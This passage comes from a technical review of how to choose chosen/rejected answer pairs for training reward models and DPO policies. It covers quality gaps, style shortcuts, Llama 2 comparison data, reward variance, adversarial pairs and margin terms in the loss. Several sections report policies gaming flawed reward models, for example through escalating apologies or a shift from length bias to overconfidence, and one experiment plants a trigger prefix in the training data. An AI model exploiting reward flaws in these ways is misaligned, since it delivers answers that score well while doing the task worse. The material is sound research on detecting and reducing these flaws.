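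They then built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average quality gap widened to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, but widening it further made no difference. Training on two of the datasets made the policy worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the largest model and the rejected answers from one of the next two in size.

The paper also has a theorem that helps explain when a surface difference does harm. In it, a simple classifier, the student, learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers. Part of that difference points toward the truth, and the rest comes from the teachers' quirks. When there are many dimensions, the quirks rarely line up with the student's existing mistakes, so training helps at first, but the quirks build up if it continues for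 long.

Suppose the teachers are right 70.5% and 59.7% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to each other's and to the student's. A student that starts at 74.7% accuracy can reach about 75.2% before its accuracy begins to decline. An untrained student ends up learning exactly the direction of the difference between the teachers, including their quirks, and is right only 57.5% of the time.

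A policy entering DPO can already write good answers, so it resembles the first student. A reward model also builds on a pretrained network, but its scoring layer is new and it has to learn what counts as better from the pairs, so it may be closer to the second student. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the theorem uses a simpler loss than DPO or reward-model training, but the explanation fits the next result well.

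### Thirty models against two

The ActiveUltraFeedback experiments of Melikidze and colleagues, which drew answers from 30 open models, are the best available comparison of ways to pair answers for a reward model. An earlier section gave six of the results, and the table below covers all nine pairing rules. It also adds the average gap between the judge's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, on a five-point scale, and the gain from training a policy on the same pairs with DPO. The reward-model gains are on RewardBench 2, and the DPO gains are averages over four benchmarks.

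| Rule for picking two answers | Judged gap | Reward-model gain | DPO gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaUCB: widest gap the uncertainty allows | 2.59 | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| MaxMin: best and worst of 30 | 3.32 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| DRTS: highest and lowest of 30 randomly drawn plausible scores | 2.78 | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| InfoMax: most uncertain outcome | 0.51 | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| UltraFeedback: best of four random answers and one of the others | 0.94 | +0.287 | +0.036 |
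| Random | 0.96 | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| MaxMinLCB: a likely winner and its closest rival | 0.18 | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| DTS: two answers that each might be best | 0.27 | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| DeltaQwen: always Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 1.63 | +0.100 | +0.137 |

The quality gap isn't all that matters. DeltaQwen's gap is between those of random pairs and DRTS, at about 1.7 times that of random pairs, but its reward model gained little more than a third as much as the one trained on random pairs. InfoMax has about half the gap of random pairs and did slightly better, though the difference is within the noise.

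Melikidze and colleagues found the same failure on three other sets of prompts. DeltaQwen came last for reward models each time, with gains between 0.085 and 0.153, while random pairs gained between 0.223 and 0.360. In policy training, DeltaQwen had the best DPO average on three of the four prompt sets, but its pairs did worse than random ones with two related training methods, IPO and SimPO.

The cause is probably the lack of variety that Melikidze and colleagues blame, rather than inverted labels. Some of DeltaQwen's labels must be wrong, but the better answer would still score higher even if a fifth of them were inverted.

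The reward model may also have learned to recognize which model wrote an answer. In the DeltaQwen data, the chosen answer always comes from the 32B model, but it isn't always better, because the small model sometimes answers just as well. A reward model that can tell the two apart can therefore predict the training labels better from the source than from quality, but this doesn't help on a test with answers from other models. With random pairs from 30 models, most models appear sometimes as chosen and sometimes as rejected, so the source is a much weaker clue.

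The experiment didn't measure this, so it is a conjecture about the DeltaQwen result, though it has some indirect support. Fein and colleagues measured how closely each of 4,800 answers matched a language model's style by calculating how much more likely the answer was under that model than under a panel of others. All five reward models' scores correlated with this measure. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. These correlations don't prove bias, since answers in the style of a good model may really be better.

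It is unclear how many sources are enough. The researchers tested smaller pools only with DPO. The five largest and five smallest models gave a gain of 0.090, compared with 0.112 for all 30 models and 0.017 for the 15 largest. Ten models may be enough if they differ in quality.

### The same answers with different labels

One way to separate source from quality is to keep the answers and change the labels. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) did this with DPO. For each of 60,000 prompts, it paired an answer from Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) with one from Mistral (7 billion). In one dataset, the answer that a public reward model scored higher was labeled as chosen, and this was Gemma's about 70% of the time. In the other, Gemma's answer was always labeled as chosen.

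Training on the fixed labels produced lower win rates than training on the judged labels. For a small Llama 3.2 policy, the length-controlled win rate was 14.2% before training, 20.0% after training on the judged labels and 10.3% after training on the fixed ones. For Llama 2, the figures were 12.6%, 14.1% and 13.3%. Gemma's answers contained more emojis and differed in other aspects of style, and policies trained to prefer Gemma's answers learned these features.

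Judging each pair corrects the roughly 30% of labels that are wrong according to the reward model, and it also stops the source from perfectly predicting the label. Either change could account for the improvement, so the improvement still doesn't show that the source was the cause.

Pairs of answers from the same model did best. When Huang and Goyal sampled five answers from the Llama 3.2 policy and paired the best with the worst, the win rate was 22.8%, and with five answers from Gemma it was 24.6%. Two answers by the same model share most of their style, so more of the difference between them is likely to be in quality.

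To put a number on this, Huang and Goyal divide the difference a developer wants by the total difference:

DCRM = (σ(reward margin) − 0.5) / (edit distance + probability distance + 1)

The reward margin comes from a trusted reward model. The edit distance is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one answer into the other. The probability distance is the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities under the starting policy. If two pairs each have a reward margin of 2, the pair with an edit distance of 5 and a probability distance of 3 has a DCRM of 0.381/9, or 0.042, while the pair with distances of 400 and 100 has a DCRM of 0.0008.

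Across many DPO runs, a dataset's average DCRM correlated with the improvement in win rate at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. Choosing the highest-DCRM pair from an existing pool of answers also produced better policies than choosing the pair with the widest reward margin.

The idea seems more useful than the formula for reward-model data. Edit distance counts every changed word as unwanted, including words that make an answer better, so a pair with one thorough answer and one lazy answer gets a low value. The numerator never exceeds 0.5, so even a very wide quality gap cannot make up for this. If the trusted reward model is biased toward long answers, the formula also counts extra length as quality.

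### Giving the stronger model the bad answers

A developer pairing answers from two models can also reverse the models' usual roles. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, an Nvidia report on training reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took good answers from the weaker model and bad answers from the stronger one. They had a language model rewrite each prompt to be slightly off topic, then had the stronger model answer the rewritten version. The resulting answer is fluent and well organized but doesn't address the original prompt.

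This produces opposed pairs, in which the rejected answer is the more polished one. If the rest of the data has taught the reward model to associate polish with the chosen answer, these pairs counteract that association, and the model has to use the prompt to get them right. The researchers consider the reversal essential because the two answers would otherwise be too easy to tell apart. They also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, but that did not work.

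The two models were successive versions of DeepSeek-V3, so their styles were probably already similar. The generated pairs were mixed with about 46,000 human-labeled ones in a set of 82,000. The mixture matters because a reward model trained only on reversed pairs could get every pair right with another shortcut, preferring whatever the weaker model wrote.

Wang, Lee and colleagues report strong reward models, but their comparisons vary the base model and not the data, so we don't know how much the reversed pairs contributed. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 92.0% with a 7-billion-parameter base model to 95.2% with a 72-billion-parameter one, and smaller reward models relied more on style. Policies trained with the smaller reward models also lost more of their benchmark score after correction for style. A shortcut that misleads a 7-billion-parameter reward model may therefore do less harm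 to a much larger one.

### Removing one feature at a time

Another approach is to keep the pairs and correct the reward model's scores. Fein and colleagues average the model's internal state over padded answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and remove the resulting direction from the state of every answer the model scores. On math problems with 64 candidate answers each, this cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007, but the share of problems where the top-scoring answer was correct rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

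Correcting a reward model's bias toward one surface feature can leave the policy free to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against a leading public reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. With no penalty, the policy's expressed confidence and accuracy did not change during training. With a penalty, its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. It also got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

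Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as the pressure to score well moving from length to confidence. A more mundane effect may also have contributed, since hedging takes words and a per-token penalty encourages the policy to drop its hedges first. In either case, the length statistics looked better while the answers got worse.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a fix that removes the bias from one that moves it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers a policy produces when trained to maximize the corrected reward. Of 30 published methods for reducing such biases, none came with the evidence needed to show that the bias was gone.

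### Answers to other prompts

Liu and colleagues found a way to balance many surface features at once, using pairs that a person could judge in a second or two. They pair an answer to a prompt with an answer to an unrelated prompt, and label the first answer as chosen.

The method works because the irrelevant answers come from the same dataset. For each prompt, they draw the chosen and rejected answers of two other prompts, which makes four irrelevant answers. Both of the prompt's own answers beat all four, so there are eight new pairs. Suppose chosen answers are on average 60 words longer than rejected ones:

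| Relevant answer (now chosen) | Irrelevant answer (now rejected) | Pairs | Average lead in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally chosen | Originally chosen | 2 | 0 |
| Originally chosen | Originally rejected | 2 | +60 |
| Originally rejected | Originally chosen | 2 | −60 |
| Originally rejected | Originally rejected | 2 | 0 |

The leads cancel, as do any leads from bold text, exclamation marks, favorite phrases or other features that do not depend on the prompt, including features nobody has thought to measure. The third row consists of opposed pairs. The researchers also pair the irrelevant answers with one another and label those six pairs as ties.

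They tested this on 700,000 pairs from public datasets. Their model reads both answers together and outputs a preference, so it is similar but not identical to the reward models described so far. They first trained a model on the original data, then kept only the new pairs on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Judging by the published totals, they kept about a third of the candidates. These pairs are easy for people, but the model had not yet learned them. In many of them, the irrelevant answer probably had the more attractive style. In the final dataset, chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones, whereas in the original data the chosen answer was longer in about 60% of pairs.

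| RewardBench category | Original pairs | With irrelevant answers added |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat-Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

The biggest improvement was on Chat-Hard, where good style is often misleading. Best-of-64 selection changed even more. The average length of the selected answers fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and their length-controlled win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%.

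Liu and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the front of 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. They then added the same prefix at random to the candidates in best-of-N selection. The model trained with irrelevant answers was less likely than the ordinary model to pick a candidate because it had the prefix.

The enlarged dataset had 2.4 million examples, more than three times as many as the original. Some of the gain may come from the additional training, since there was no comparison with an equal amount of other extra data. The ties seem to have mattered little. A DPO policy trained on the model's preferences had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% with the ties and 51.7% without them, compared with 33.5% for the original data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that the method is effective.

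The four-point loss on reasoning is a real drawback. Liu and colleagues suggest that math and code depend less on surface features, so there was less to correct. Irrelevant answers also don't train a model to find the mistake in a proof.

Pairs that match an answer to the right question against an answer to the wrong one also cannot remove a shortcut that depends on the prompt, such as agreeing with the user. A flattering answer to the right question still wins, so these pairs do not discourage flattery. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on questions the models could answer correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models favored the user's suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from the models' internal state did not solve this, because it also made them less likely to favor agreement with users who were right. The remaining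 option is to collect both pairs in which the better answer contradicts the user and pairs in which it agrees.

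## Can a reward model trained on clear pairs rank two good answers?

A reward model trained on clear pairs can rank two good answers if they differ in the same qualities that separated good answers from bad ones in its training data. If they differ in something else, the model has learned little from the clear pairs about which is better. This matters more as a policy improves, because more of its answers are good.

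Suppose a policy discloses a private address in half of its answers to some prompt. If we sample two answers, there is a 50% chance that one discloses the address and the other doesn't. Once training has cut the disclosure rate to 1%, only about 2% of pairs differ in this way. In the rest, the reward model has to rank the answers by other qualities, which a dataset of refusals and disclosures does not cover.

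### How Meta's pairs drifted closer

The best record of this drift comes from Llama 2, a family of open chat models that Meta released in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 1.4 million human comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers from recent versions of the model, and rated their preference from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta kept sampling new answers because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy starts writing answers unlike those in the training data.

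Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs with the weakest rating rose sharply and the share with the strongest rating fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the improving policy, which left annotators choosing between two equally good answers. Meta also asked for harder prompts over time, which may have affected the ratings. The batches grew from about 5,600 comparisons to 249,000, and 45% of all comparisons came from the last three, where close pairs were more common.

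Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested both on held-out pairs. The table shows how often each model scored the annotator's preferred answer higher.

| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
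| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |

The low figures in the last column are partly due to labeling errors. If 60% of labels on the closest pairs mark the truly better answer, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 60% of them. A score of 54.7% would then mean that the model picks the better answer about 74% of the time. If only 55% of the labels are right, the same score would mean that it does so about 97% of the time. Without several labels per pair, nobody can tell whether a reward model ranks close pairs badly or ranks them well but disagrees with noisy labels.

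Nor do these figures show that clear pairs fail to teach fine distinctions, because Meta trained both models on close pairs too.

### What carries over from clear pairs

Suppose that a reward model scores answers only on safety and thoroughness, and that in every clear pair the chosen answer is 3 points safer and 1 point more thorough. Training raises the weights on safety and thoroughness in a 3-to-1 ratio. When the margin on the clear pairs reaches 6, the weight on safety is 1.8 and the weight on thoroughness is 0.6. If two equally safe answers differ by 0.5 in thoroughness, the margin between them is 0.3. The model ranks them correctly, but a slight bias toward a surface feature could reverse the order. If the clear pairs had not differed in thoroughness, the margin between these two answers would be zero.

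Llama 2's safety reward model showed a similar pattern. In 18% of the safety pairs the chosen answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. The model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of the safe-versus-unsafe pairs, but on only 56.9% of pairs with two safe answers and 59.9% of pairs with two unsafe ones. The 94.3% figure is somewhat inflated because Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

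The closeness of the answers does not fully explain the low scores. The safety model scored 64.6% on helpfulness pairs rated "significantly better", 16 points below the helpfulness model, even though one answer in each pair was clearly better. It was trained mostly on safety comparisons, which did not give it enough training in judging helpfulness. About a tenth of its training data was helpfulness pairs, and Touvron and colleagues found that these were especially useful for ranking two safe answers.

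In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the transfer more directly. They treated a public reward model's scores as the truth, so label noise played no part. They trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts for which both answers came from the policy they wanted to improve, a small model with 2.8 billion parameters. The remaining prompts kept their UltraFeedback answers, which came from other models.

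| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The reward model trained only on other models' answers did better than chance on the policy's own pairs, but worse than one trained on those pairs. A reward model trained on an even mixture of the two came close to the best result on both tests. Two samples from one small policy are probably closer in quality than two answers from different models, which may explain part of the drop. The two sets of answers also differ in style. The policy was too weak to produce many good answers.

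### Which mistakes cost the most?

Touvron and colleagues say that accuracy on distinct answers matters most for improving the policy. They do not test this, but simple arithmetic supports it when clear pairs are common enough. Suppose the quality gap is 3 in pairs rated "significantly better" and 0.3 in pairs rated "negligibly better", and that every disagreement between the model and the labels is a real mistake. The helpfulness model disagreed with 19.3% of labels in the first group and 45.3% in the second, so the average loss in quality would be 0.58 per clear pair and 0.14 per close one. Clear pairs would account for most of the loss if they made up more than about 19% of the comparisons. Their share may well fall below that as the policy improves, and close pairs would then account for more.

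Recent theory gives more weight to the order of the best answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, rank every answer the starting policy might write by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A reward model may shuffle these ranks. Reinforcement learning with the usual drift penalty then makes each answer more likely in proportion to exp(u/β), where u is the rank the reward model assigns and β is the strength of the penalty. If q(u) is the true rank of the answer placed at u, the trained policy's answers have

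average true rank = ∫ q(u) × exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. At a β of 0.1, the policy moves about as far from the starting model as it would under best-of-9 selection. Answers in the top tenth of the reward model's ranking then get 63% of the probability, and those in the bottom half get less than 1%. The formula gives these results for different mistakes:

| Mistake in the reward model's ranking | Average true rank |
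|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Worst half in reverse order | 0.90 |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 0.89 |
| Best half in reverse order | 0.60 |

Reversing the worst half of the answers does almost no harm, while reversing the best half removes three quarters of the improvement over the starting average of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model can guide reinforcement learning well if it ranks the top answers correctly, even if it misorders the rest among themselves.

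This fits the view from Llama 2 better than it first appears to. Reversing the best half lowers the average substantially because it puts middling answers above excellent ones, which are far apart in quality. Reversing only the best tenth, where the answers are close, lowers it by 0.01. The harmful mistakes are therefore in ranking distinct answers near the top of the range, and a dataset of good-versus-terrible pairs does not contain those comparisons. Finer distinctions matter more under stronger optimization. At a β of 0.02, reversing the best tenth lowers the average from 0.98 to 0.92.

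Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared two answers and added criteria that distinguished them. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to satisfy the rubrics. On medical prompts, the policy's win rate against a stronger model was 21.7% with the initial rubrics. It was 22.4% when GPT-4.1 had refined the rubrics by comparing two good answers, 26.5% with two great answers, and 31.4% with four pairs of great answers.

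The rubrics also became better at ranking strong answers. Their agreement with the judge on such pairs rose from 40.3% to 42.2% with one good pair and to 49.2% with four great ones. These figures are below 50% because the paper counts ties as mistakes. Agreement on weaker answers also rose, from 66.2% to 68.9% with four great pairs. But GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and acted as the judge, so it may have favored its own rubrics. Comparisons are also used differently to improve a rubric than to train a Bradley-Terry reward model. When the researchers added 5,000 answers from stronger models to an ordinary reward model's training data, the model did not become better at guiding the policy.

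### Order is not enough

A reward model can rank good answers perfectly and still train a policy slowly. Razin and colleagues define *reward variance* as half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy. When the variance is low, the policy's answers all earn nearly the same reward, so reinforcement learning gets little signal about which ones to favor. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles this minimum time.

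They tested this by shrinking the differences between the true scores without changing their order. This reward model was perfectly accurate, but it improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that ranked only about 60% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. Across the reward functions they compared, true improvement after one pass over the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of reward variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation may not be typical, because they compared only a handful of reward functions and built one of them to be accurate but slow to improve the policy.

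Variance depends on squared differences, so two answers whose scores are 4 apart contribute 64 times as much to it as two that are 0.5 apart. Early in training, when the policy still writes some bad answers, distinct pairs therefore supply most of the signal, which supports the Llama 2 view. Later, if the reward model gives all good answers nearly the same score, the policy will have little to learn from. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because a policy that learns quickly from wrong scores will eventually get worse.

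A follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), examines which scoring mistakes affect a policy. An answer generally gains probability only if it scores above the policy's current average. Misordering answers below that average is therefore mostly harmless, and a bad answer only needs to score low enough to stay there. Clear pairs are well suited to teaching a reward model to score bad answers that low. A bad answer with a middling score is more dangerous, because the policy can get stuck on it for a long time even if better answers score higher.

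A better starting policy has a higher average, so more of the harmless mistakes are among poor answers and more of the harmful ones are among decent answers. Shang and colleagues also built accuracy measures that count only harmful mistakes. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. Their proofs cover a simple policy answering a single prompt.

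### Bad answers the policy has yet to write

The case for concentrating on good answers depends on bad ones staying at the bottom of the ranking. The reversals in the table above keep them there, because they move answers in the worst half only within that half. If a reward model instead places the worst 1% of answers above all the others, the same formula gives an average true rank of 0.81 at a β of 0.1. This lowers the average about eight times as much as reversing the best tenth does. With the worst 10% on top, the average falls to 0.37, below the starting policy's 0.5.

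A reward model can make such a mistake and still look accurate on ordinary answers. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, and the reward model's score mixes true acceptability with an irrelevant feature:

| Answer | Chance of being sampled | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
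| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it will pass most tests on pairs sampled from this policy. But best-of-N selection will choose the third answer whenever it appears. Average acceptability rises from 0.74 with a single sample to 0.84 with 4 samples, but falls to 0.54 with 64, because the third answer is among the 64 candidates 73% of the time.

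Reinforcement learning can find such answers too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologized more and more until training collapsed. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores for very unlikely answers have a negligible effect, but the probability below which an answer counts as very unlikely shrinks exponentially with training time, so their result gives little protection in a long training run.

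The remedy may be more clear pairs, provided they add something new to the reward model's training. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* looks for such pairs by training a policy to write answers that one reward model scores above average and a second scores very low. This exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and the third overrated text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the mistakes.

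The researchers then paired each bad answer with an ordinary one and added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data of a new reward model. A person could label such pairs at a glance, yet policies trained with the new model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. Adding many more pairs made the policy worse in a simulated test, perhaps because the bad answers resembled one another. The search also misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate. The full procedure takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

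Meta kept old data for a similar reason. It first trained its reward models on public datasets of other models' answers, including HH-RLHF. Once Meta had its own comparisons, it could have dropped these datasets, since its reward models only had to score Llama 2's answers. Touvron and colleagues saw no sign that the older data did harm, and kept it because it might help the reward model generalize and stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. They do not report testing this benefit, but the decision fits the later evidence, since old pairs include answers that the current policy rarely writes.

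### What an average accuracy hides

A reward model's overall accuracy can hide how poorly it ranks similar answers. RewardBench's Chat category mostly pairs good answers with much worse ones, while the differences in Chat-Hard are subtle. The ordinary reward model in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* scored 97.2% on Chat, 61.2% on Chat-Hard and 83.3% overall. The adversarial pairs raised the overall score by only 0.7 points, which leaves out most of their benefit.

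RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice subtle differences in content and resist attractive style, reports three levels of difficulty. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces its results for several public reward models:

| Reward model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.6% | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 71.0% | 92.4% | 75.2% | 45.5% |
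| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 72.1% | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6% | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The second and third models have almost the same average, but the third is 17 points better on hard pairs and 13 points worse on easy ones. A score of 42% on the hard pairs is below chance, so something in those pairs must mislead the reward model. It is probably style, given what the benchmark tests.

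Even accuracy on a single kind of pair can hide a serious weakness. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies reward models that give correct answers higher scores on average but spread their scores for wrong answers more widely. As N grows, the highest-scoring wrong answer eventually catches up with the highest-scoring correct one. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with means μ and standard deviations σ, this happens at roughly

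N = exp((μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2 × (σ_wrong − σ_correct)²))

Suppose the means differ by 1 and the scores of correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, the reward model ranks 73% of correct-versus-wrong pairs correctly and N is about 3,000. If it is 1.5, accuracy falls only to 71%, but N falls to about 7. Clear pairs can help by widening the gap between the means and, if their bad answers are unusual, by reducing the number of wrong answers with very high scores.

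### RewardBench 2 and current models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing earns 25% instead of the 50% it would earn with pairs. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench.

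Part of that drop comes from the format. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would rank the correct answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent. In practice, an underrated correct answer tends to score below several wrong ones at once, so the drop due to the format is somewhat smaller.

The next table compares the best model in the original results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with an older and larger one, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2.

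| Domain | What the reward model must do | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Reject off-topic answers | 98.4% | 91.7% |
| Safety | Judge when to comply and when to refuse | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| Factuality | Detect factual errors, some of them subtle | 84.6% | 76.7% |
| Ties | Prefer every correct answer without strongly favoring one | 81.2% | 81.8% |
| Math | Find the correct solution | 77.6% | 67.2% |
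| Precise instruction following | Notice a broken rule, such as a banned letter | 66.3% | 37.5% |
| Average | | 84.1% | 75.3% |

Both models score nearly perfectly on safety and lowest on detecting a broken rule in an answer that may otherwise be good. Such an answer is still wrong, so the benchmark tests whether a model can detect hidden flaws more than whether it can rank two good answers. That may be why best-against-worst pairs worked so well on it in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments.

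RewardBench 2 scores are better at predicting how well a reward model picks the best of several answers than how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. They also trained policies with 17 reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good ones. Some high-scoring reward models did poorly because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

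Top scores have risen slowly since then. In a June comparison in *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the same Skywork model still scored 84.1%, the highest of any reward model that outputs a single score. The paper's own system has a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, follow a written procedure, consult criteria and run checks before judging. It scored 85.0%, or 86.0% with extra material for each prompt. Without the procedure, Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.1%. *EnGRICH* (2026), an October study of reward models that learn from human critiques, still uses the benchmark as one of its seven tests but leaves out the ties.

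The differences are much larger on IF-RewardBench, which measures how closely a judge's ranking of answers to detailed instructions matches a reference ranking. It uses Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues list an average of 0.133 for the Skywork model, 0.411 for Qwen3.5-27B alone and 0.524 for their full system. Ignoring ties, about 57%, 71% and 76% of pairs are therefore in the right order. So a reward model can be among the best at finding the one correct answer out of four and still do little better than chance at ranking a whole set of answers.

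## Should clear pairs count for more in the loss?

Giving clear pairs more weight in the loss has made reward models about one percentage point more accurate in the few published comparisons. In the most detailed comparison, multiplying the loss on clear pairs worked better than requiring a wider gap between the two answers' scores. Both changes depend on reliable ratings of how much better the chosen answer is. Lambert notes that most reward models have no regularization beyond the standard loss, so most developers make neither change.

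### One pair under four losses

The plain Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(m), where m is the margin. One way to change it is to put a *margin term* c inside the logistic function:

loss = −log σ(m − c)

The model now has to score the chosen answer c points above the rejected one to reach the loss that a tie used to give. The name is confusing because the developer picks c, while the model produces m.

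A *multiplier* k goes outside the logarithm instead:

loss = −k × log σ(m)

The third change is label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the chosen answer from 1 to a value such as 0.95. It helped on the tenth of HH-RLHF pairs with the strongest preferences.

Suppose raters called the chosen answer much better, and the reward model already scores it 2 points higher, a margin of 2. The table shows the loss on this pair, followed by how strongly the loss pushes the margin wider at 2 and, for comparison, at two other values. A negative push narrows the margin. For the plain loss, the push is the gradient weight.

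| Loss | Loss at margin 2 | Push at margin 0 | Push at margin 2 | Push at margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Margin term of 3 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Multiplier of 3 | 0.38 | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing, target 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

At a margin of 2, the margin term makes the gradient six times as large as under the plain loss, and the multiplier makes it three times as large. The multiplier mostly affects pairs the model has not yet learned, while the margin term keeps widening the score gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

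Label smoothing weakens the push to widen the margin between the two answers' scores, so a single target for all pairs makes clear pairs count for less. A developer can instead give clearer pairs a higher target. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as examples for four strengths of preference. With those targets, training stops widening the margin at about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. At a margin of 2, training would still widen the margin only for the clearest kind of pair.

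### Why a multiplier need not force extreme scores

A multiplier of 3 has the same effect as putting three copies of a pair in the same training batch. If 5% of the labels on clear pairs are inverted, the multiplier triples the gradient from those labels too. The gradients from correct and inverted labels therefore still balance at a margin of 2.9, as they do under the plain loss. This margin corresponds to the 19-to-1 odds that a rater's label is correct.

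A margin term moves that balance. If e is the share of inverted labels, the margin settles where

(1 − e) × σ(c − m) = e × σ(c + m)

With c at 3 and the same 5% of inverted labels, the margin settles at 5.9. That margin corresponds to odds of about 360 to 1, although the raters' choices support only 19 to 1.

If all the labels are correct, neither loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin, but the multiplier inflates scores less than the margin term does. Once the margin is wide, the multiplier makes the gradient 3 times as large as under the plain loss, while the margin term makes it exp(3), or about 20, times as large. After equally long runs of plain gradient descent on one correctly labeled clear pair, the margin is wider than under the plain loss by about ln 3, or 1.1, with the multiplier and by about 3 with the margin term.

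### The margin term in Llama 2 and Llama 3

For Llama 2, Meta added a margin term to the reward model's loss and made it larger for pairs that annotators rated further apart. Touvron and colleagues tested two sets of margin values on the helpfulness reward model and compared them with the loss without a margin. The table shows how often each version agreed with the annotators.

| Margin terms, from strongest to weakest rating | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
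|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
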